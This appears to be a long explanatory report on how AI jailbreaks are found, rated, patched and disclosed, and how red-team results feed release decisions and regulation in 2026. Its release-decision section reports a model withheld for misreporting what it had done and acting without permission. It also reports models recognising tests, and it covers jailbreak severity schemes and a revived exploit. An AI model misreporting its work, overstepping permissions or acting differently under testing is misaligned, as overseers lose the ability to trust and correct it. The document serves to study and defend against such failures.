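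During the shutdown, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Anthropic could not have tested a classifier against that criterion. On June 30 the company acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It had begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

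The reported terms of the settlement also don't specify how serious a bypass would have to be to justify reimposing the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

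## How reported failures are rated and patched

The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is, what to fix and when, but in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, a government decided how serious the jailbreak was. When someone finds a failure in a released model, the developer reproduces it, rates its severity, puts a quick block in place, retrains a safeguard and tests the result. Sometimes the developer or the person who found the failure also makes it public.

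### Finding and reproducing a failure

Developers find some failures by monitoring how people use their models. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use, but the least skilled in this group used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, so the count was a poor guide to skill. Using AI in the more demanding stages of an attack was a better sign of danger. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure how many Anthropic missed.

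Outsiders report other failures, and under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, those who report a jailbreak should give enough detail for the company to replicate it. Replication can still take many attempts because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works once in 20 tries on average, the developer has to send it 59 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. The developer also needs the same version of the model and the whole conversation, since the last message alone may not reproduce the failure.

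Anthropic keeps a record of traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, which lets it check whether anyone else used a technique before somebody reported it. The drawback is that the company holds a month of all users' conversations with these models, nearly all of them innocent. If a report arrives six weeks after an attack, the ordinary record of that attack is gone.

### Two scales for severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the standard that had been missing in June. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". In November the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, which it is revising. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until December 21.

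Both schemes score a jailbreak on four dimensions, under slightly different names. The Forum scores each dimension from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The table shows what the Forum's lowest and highest scores mean.

| Anthropic's name | The Forum's name | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing tools and models can do | Model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
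| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

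Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known flaw. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The Forum groups the first two dimensions in the table as severity and the other two as likelihood, then adds the results for a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

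Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Suppose every point on every dimension tripled the risk. A jailbreak with scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* would then carry a risk proportional to

3^(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

and two extra points anywhere would make it nine times as serious. The formula fails when the capability gain is zero, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk however many people know it. That case therefore needs a rule of its own.

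Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that became public in December 2021. Imagine that a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw when no other tool could. An assessor might score it like this:

1. The model has done an expert's work, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it, so the capability gain is 4, the top score on Anthropic's version of this dimension.
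2. The technique works on this single vulnerability, so breadth is 0.
3. Turning the answer into an attack still takes some skill, so ease of weaponization is, say, 2.
4. The finder has reported the technique confidentially, so discoverability is 0.

The sum is 6. Anthropic could still raise the final level, because its listed reasons for doing so include a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. If somebody posted the technique online, the discoverability score would rise to its maximum and increase the sum. Today, the same jailbreak would get a capability gain of zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so it would be rated CJS-0 even though the model's answer had not changed.

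Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's other, simpler examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks gets a rating of CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 is harder to rate. The capability gain would be zero if assessors considered only the flaws in Amazon's report, because weaker models found the same ones, but it could be higher if they considered what the technique might do with more difficult code. The draft measures how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which could mean either. It also gives the most weight to the factor Anthropic stressed in its own defense. That may well be the right factor, but the overlap is a reason to have people outside the company do the scoring.

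A falling score can also be misleading. One model's jailbreak matters less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so its score should fall, but that doesn't mean the public is safer. The score would fall just as far if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards.

### Lessons from rating software flaws

Software engineers have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades, but they don't always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports that in November 2026 Oracle rated a new Java flaw 8.1, while Calif, the security firm that found it, rated it 9.2 using a newer version of CVSS. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

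Even if raters agreed on a score, that would not be enough if the score left out something important. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency no longer uses CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and has adopted a decision procedure that is based on more of the circumstances. Jailbreak ratings have a similar gap, because a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live computer systems.

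The two industry schemes also don't count how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does, rating a technique that works on ten models as more severe than one that works on a single model. This would have mattered in 2025, when two jailbreaks worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) rated each as low in severity on its own but warned that their reach across the industry increased the risk. The number of other affected models may not matter much to a company deciding what to patch, but anyone deciding whom to warn needs to know it.

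### What a patch changes

The Java flaw, called Java4Shell, shows what a patch does in ordinary software. The defect was in one way of decoding data that only some processors use. The maintainers published a fix, and a computer with the fixed version no longer has that defect. Distribution is slow because each supplier of Java releases the fix on its own schedule, and each customer has to find and update every copy.

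A language model has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can respond quickly by banning an account, filtering out a known phrase or lowering a classifier's threshold, but attackers can reword the phrase, and a lower threshold blocks more harmless requests. For a longer-lasting patch, the developer collects examples of the jailbreak, trains a classifier or the model itself on them, and replaces the old parameters on its servers with the new ones. Everyone who uses the hosted model gets the patch at once, which is an advantage over Java. However, training makes a family of attacks less likely to succeed, and some of them may still work.

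A very simple classifier shows why. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *w*·*x*, and blocks the prompt if the score is above zero. When the developer trains it on a jailbreak *x* that it missed, training adds some multiple *c* of *x* to the weights. The score of any other prompt *x*′ then changes by

*c* (*x*·*x*′)

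where *x*·*x*′ measures how similar the two prompts look to the classifier. The table uses *c* = 3 and made-up scores.

| Prompt | Similarity to the jailbreak | Old score | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | Blocked |
| A close rewording | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.4 | Blocked |
| A distant variant | 0.1 | −2.0 | −1.7 | Gets through |
| A harmless request with similar wording | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Blocked by mistake |

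Real classifiers are far more complicated, and developers reduce both kinds of error by adding varied attacks and harmless requests to the training examples. But the table suggests that a developer who retests only the reported jailbreak will miss the distant variant and the new false positive. The developer should also rerun older attacks, because retraining can weaken a defense that used to work.

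### How well fast patching works

*Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers put less effort into building a perfect defense and more into blocking whole families of jailbreaks soon after seeing an example. The researchers used a language model to write many similar attacks, a step they called jailbreak proliferation, and then trained a filter on them. With one example of each kind of attack, their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants unlike the training data by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

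Suppose a jailbreak and its variants all worked 60 percent of the time before the patch. If the patch reduced their success rates by those factors, the original kind would work 0.25 percent of the time and the variants 4 percent. An attacker who kept trying variants would succeed after 25 attempts on average, so the patch would be much more effective if the developer also banned accounts after repeated failures. The 2024 study used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against people who study the patched system and adapt.

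More recent evidence from attacks on commercial models is mixed. Anthropic's June 2026 patch blocks nearly all uses of the technique Amazon reported, but Trajectory Labs took only five days to revive its browser exploit after an earlier change to the safeguards. In July, Timm and colleagues tried reworded public jailbreaks on four flagship models. The jailbreaks failed on two, so companies can apparently block more than the exact wording of known attacks, though some have not.

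A developer also can't patch an attack until somebody notices it, and Peng and colleagues list real-time detection among the problems that need more research. Suppose an attacker takes 60 days to find a jailbreak, the developer takes 10 days to notice it and 5 to patch it, and then the attacker starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for 15 days out of every 75, or 20 percent of the time. Patching in one day instead of five would reduce that to about 15 percent, and noticing in two days instead of ten would reduce it to about 10 percent. Blocking variants matters more than speed in this example, because if the patch missed so many that the attacker found a new one in 5 days, the attacker would have a working jailbreak 75 percent of the time.

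### Bounties, secrecy and deadlines

Developers pay some outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers the company had not yet released. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 paid $55,000 to four teams, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Under the terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic sets each payment at its discretion, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

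In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to leaving so much to the developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading companies before release. They write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the failures are, set their own deadlines for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Finders have the opposite incentive, since a severe finding earns them more money and attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric with an independent appeal, which would guard against both incentives.

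Some researchers can't get an answer when they report a failure. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both points are partly right, because a quick patch can greatly reduce a family of attacks while the underlying weakness remains. Google would benefit from knowing about jailbreaks whether or not it can fix them quickly.

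The other complaint is secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks may not discuss their findings elsewhere without its consent, even after a fix, and OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, it is unclear whether the finder may warn that company. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened an unpaid cybersecurity program with looser terms. Anyone can report a jailbreak to it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding once they and Anthropic agree on the timing.

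Software researchers often give a company a few months to fix a flaw before they publish it. Jailbreaks justify somewhat more caution, because a published prompt gives attackers a starting point for variants that the patch may have missed. That is a good reason to keep the exact prompt and the harmful answers secret, but not to hide that the failure happened or how long it lasted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take about the same position. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and publish figures on how long each takes to fix its failures.

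The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988, took a similar role for two AI jailbreaks in 2025. It notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published a warning on April 25. CERT/CC reported that vendors had changed their services to prevent the attacks. However, the only company statement it published came from DeepSeek, which considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. A clearinghouse would need more power to make companies explain what they did about a reported failure.

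### Failures that patches cannot reach

All of these repairs depend on the developer controlling the model. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. The company can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the old one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Old copies of Java also stay in use after a fix is released, but their owners usually want to install the fix, while someone using a language model to plan a crime does not want a safer version.

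Some failures of open-weight models can still be repaired. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded 64.7 percent of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in Gray Swan's tests. A business that runs Kimi on its own servers is the victim of such attacks and wants protection, and it can add filters and restrict what the model may do. But it has to do that work itself, so Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter argues that such users need a model with reasonable alignment built in, iAfrica reports.

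To limit misuse by the person running the model, a developer has to act before publishing it. One option is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. But much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and solving problems, which a developer has good reason to keep. A determined user could also try to restore the missing knowledge with further training.

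Open-weight models also shorten the useful life of patches to closed ones. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on a set of 70 hacking tasks. A patch that kept attackers from using Opus 4.6 for those tasks would have denied them that level of help for about four months. After that, a jailbreak of Opus 4.6 would also score close to zero for capability gain on such tasks.

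Even a developer with full control can't patch every failure, because some use an ability that honest customers need. Anthropic counts repairing known vulnerabilities as benign. It wants to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models can find, and block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. But a programmer who asks the model to check a file usually doesn't know which kind of flaw is in it, and a classifier can't determine this from the request alone. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would have to judge how hard the flaw was for other models to find. If the developer trains it to block more of these answers, defenders lose the most valuable ones. For now, Anthropic is keeping high-risk security work blocked on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

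## How test results enter the decision to release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, given the failures that testers found and those they probably missed. Leading developers first assess how dangerous the model could be, which determines what safeguards it needs. They then judge whether those safeguards have reduced the risk enough. They have published fairly detailed rules for the first step, but the second still depends mostly on undefined words such as "sufficiently".

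### What a capability threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what the safeguards during development would be, so it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had.

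OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no number for how unlikely that harm must be. If a disaster would kill 2,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it each year amounts to 20 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 0.002. A reader of the framework can't tell which of these risks would be low enough.

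The framework names relevant evidence, such as how often red-teamers succeed relative to the resources they use and how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, but it gives no passing score for any of these. The blogger ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any risk that remains after the safeguards. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, so the group is not independent of the people it advises.

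OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, conclude that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds and similarly flexible wording. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. The version adopted in February 2026 relies more on regular reports about the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches one needs an approved safety case before general release. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the purpose of a safety case for misuse is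 to show that the risk is "tolerably low". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing "unacceptable risk". This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what level of risk is unacceptable or who decides.

### From red-team hours to added harm

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm, and shows how the developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of that harm.

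Experts first write a set of requests that somebody planning such an attack would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after a given amount of time. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester would have been banned. The result is *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

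The developer also needs an estimate of how the chance of a successful attack grows with the time someone spends on it. Let *p*ᵤ be that chance with an unprotected model and *p*ₛ the chance with a safeguarded one. If an attacker with the unprotected model makes *Q* useful requests a day, then

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attacker makes 5 requests a day, so 100 requests take 20 days, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 40 days. The attacker then has the same chance of success after 60 days as someone with an unprotected model has after 20. The safeguards reduce harm because many people give up before the 60 days are over. If half of all attackers would spend 20 days on an attack but only a tenth would spend 60, the safeguards reduce the number who complete all 100 requests by four fifths.

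To get the annual risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different attackers keep trying, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the model gives the added harm. (The paper's formula for the world without the model uses the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

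The calculation continues after release, because people may find and share new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to pass the limit, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. The delay came from the long time the simulated attackers needed to finish. A company couldn't count on that delay for harms that take only days or a handful of answers, which Clymer and colleagues leave for future work.

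They call this a toy model and concede that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that err toward overstating the risk. It assumes, for example, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, which would be wrong if the AI model encouraged more people to try.

The argument also requires the model to behave in tests as it will after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by observing that models did not seem able to fake good behavior well enough to pass safety tests. Models such as Claude Mythos 5 now often recognize tests, so a developer would need new evidence that its model behaves the same way in both settings.

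### An example with invented numbers

A simpler calculation shows which inputs matter most. Suppose that *a* people a year seriously attempt a mass-casualty attack, and that a share *b* of them get past the model's safeguards. An attempt succeeds with probability *s*₁ if the attacker has the model's help and *s*₀ otherwise. The model then adds this many successful attacks per year:

*a* × *b* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

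All the numbers in this example and the table are invented. The example assumes 50 attempts a year, a 5 percent chance of bypassing the model's safeguards, and success rates of 1 in 100 with the model's help and 1 in 10,000 without it. The model then adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.0099, which is about 0.025 successful attacks a year, or one extra every 40 years. Without the model there would be one every 200 years. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

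| Input | Low | Middle | High | Added attacks per year, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | 50 | 500 | 0.0025 to 0.25 |
| Chance of bypass | 2% | 5% | 12.5% | 0.010 to 0.062 |
| Chance of success with help | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.0023 to 0.25 |
| Chance of success without help | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 to 0.023 |

Doubling any of the first three inputs roughly doubles the result, so the input with the widest plausible range adds the most uncertainty. The chance of success with help has the widest range and is probably also the least known. The number of attempts has the next widest range, and it is close. Red-teamers can estimate the chance of bypass, and police records and banned accounts give some idea of how many people try. But nobody can run an experiment to measure how often a model's help leads to a mass-casualty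 attack. Uplift trials test only parts of the work, often with very few people, as in Anthropic's chemistry trial.

Suppose the company decides to accept at most one added attack per century. With the middle values for the other inputs, the safeguards can let through at most about 2 percent of attackers. That limit falls to 0.2 percent if the chance of success with help is 1 in 10, and rises to 22 percent if it is 1 in 1,000. The same red-team result could therefore be well within the limit or far over it, depending on that chance, which red-teaming can't measure.

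The chance of bypass can also change suddenly. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone uses it, and the developer takes a month to patch it, the added risk for the year rises to about 0.064 attacks, with nearly two thirds of it coming from that month. This estimate overstates the danger from attacks that take longer than a month to prepare, but it shows why a test before release can't determine how much risk the model will add afterward.

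### Numerical limits in other industries

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies state how much risk is too much. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide each release directly, so they recommend using the risk limit to help set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on those thresholds. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit.

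In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace to produce the estimate, though somebody would still have to set the limit. Assessors trace how features of an AI system could lead to harm in society, rate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. An outsider could then see whether a low estimate came from strong safeguards or from an optimistic guess about attackers.

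Aviation regulators have put a number on a phrase as vague as "sufficiently minimize". In the United States and Europe, a system failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the target equally among them.

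Nobody can confirm such a rate with test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components and from how those failures combine.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already faced. In 1986 it set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Its target for plant design is no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. AI developers have no comparable accident history to start from, and people disagree about whether they should have to meet such targets.

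Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

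### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was first tested that summer. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organizations assess the model before release.

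Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

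Some training of Astra continued on systems that met the new requirements. This was consistent with the 2025 promise to halt development only if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard that OpenAI had said it would write first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework at the same time. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches them is learning from experience or relaxing the rules to accommodate the model.

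OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organizations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

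Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users.

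This decision is better evidence than any framework that test results can stop a release. It was also easier than most, because the company could compare the new model with one it already sold and didn't need to know how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. But a model slightly better than its predecessor would pass the same comparison even if both were unsafe.

Since then, OpenAI has described reviewing a model before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and again before public release. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it isn't yet confident that the model is aligned. As the model gains access to more people and systems, the company has to rely more on the model's good behavior.

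Apollo Research's outside assessment will examine four claims that a safety case for that behavior has to establish. As quoted by thezvi, they are that training did not reward subversion, strong red-teaming does not produce it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Red-team results bear directly on only the second. If training had rewarded subversion, a red-team test that found none would only weakly support release, because the model might have learned to hide it.

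Anthropic has since paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters meant to stop people misusing them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted that delay. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic is holding back releases until it lowers the chance of bypass, the input it controls most directly.

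### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must define when it considers a systemic risk acceptable, justify that definition and add a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by that standard. The Code itself sets no numerical limit on the probability of a disaster.

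California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, disclose their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, so a disaster that killed 100 people would fall under the law but would not count as severe harm under the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable risk, although a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined.

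Federal officials reportedly regarded the release of Claude Fable 5 as the first test of the June 2 executive order on AI, but they used export controls to force its withdrawal. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the next agreement with developers, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding.

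The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor can therefore report that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether they are strong enough for the model. Companies may also face lawsuits over how they manage risk. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

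OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. At the end of November it also proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of shared thresholds. As InfoCom reports, it would base these partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. This would give the thresholds a number, but one that measures capability and not risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published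 its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

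## Arguments for releasing models with residual risk

Neither California's law nor the EU's code sets a maximum acceptable risk, so anyone who wants to release a model with known weaknesses has to argue that the remaining risk is worth taking. Developers, security experts and academics have offered five main arguments, which are much stronger for everyday harms, such as fraud or bad advice, than for disasters that could kill thousands of people.

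### The demand for zero failures

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases across the industry. Every current model would probably break a zero-failure rule, so it couldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and none on Claude Fable 5, but both models would fail. Under such a rule, better safeguards wouldn't help a company unless they were perfect.

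ARI cites Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia to show why security planners accept some weakness. The drones were hidden in freight trucks. Russia could have searched every truck that entered the country, but only at enormous cost.

This argument identifies the drawbacks of a zero-failure rule but doesn't establish that they outweigh its benefits. Whether Russia should have searched the trucks depends partly on how valuable the bombers were. A society could likewise decide that a model able to help someone start a pandemic should stay unreleased until somebody learns how to secure it. The rule might also be less disruptive than Anthropic suggests, because a government could apply it only to new models with dangerous capabilities and leave existing models on sale. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models, announced in November, suggests that a developer can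 survive a temporary halt.

### Risks that people already accept

People use cars and medicines that sometimes kill, because they think the benefits are worth the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that defending the status quo can hold back progress, as when people resist self-driving cars despite the cars' better safety record. By the same reasoning, an AI model that sometimes fails may be worth releasing if it does less harm than what it replaces.

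The robotaxi company Waymo has unusually good data for such a comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 percent fewer. The cars also had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

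The human figure comes from police reports, which Waymo adjusted because about 32 percent of injury crashes never get reported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. These are Waymo's own figures, but *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, similarly reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

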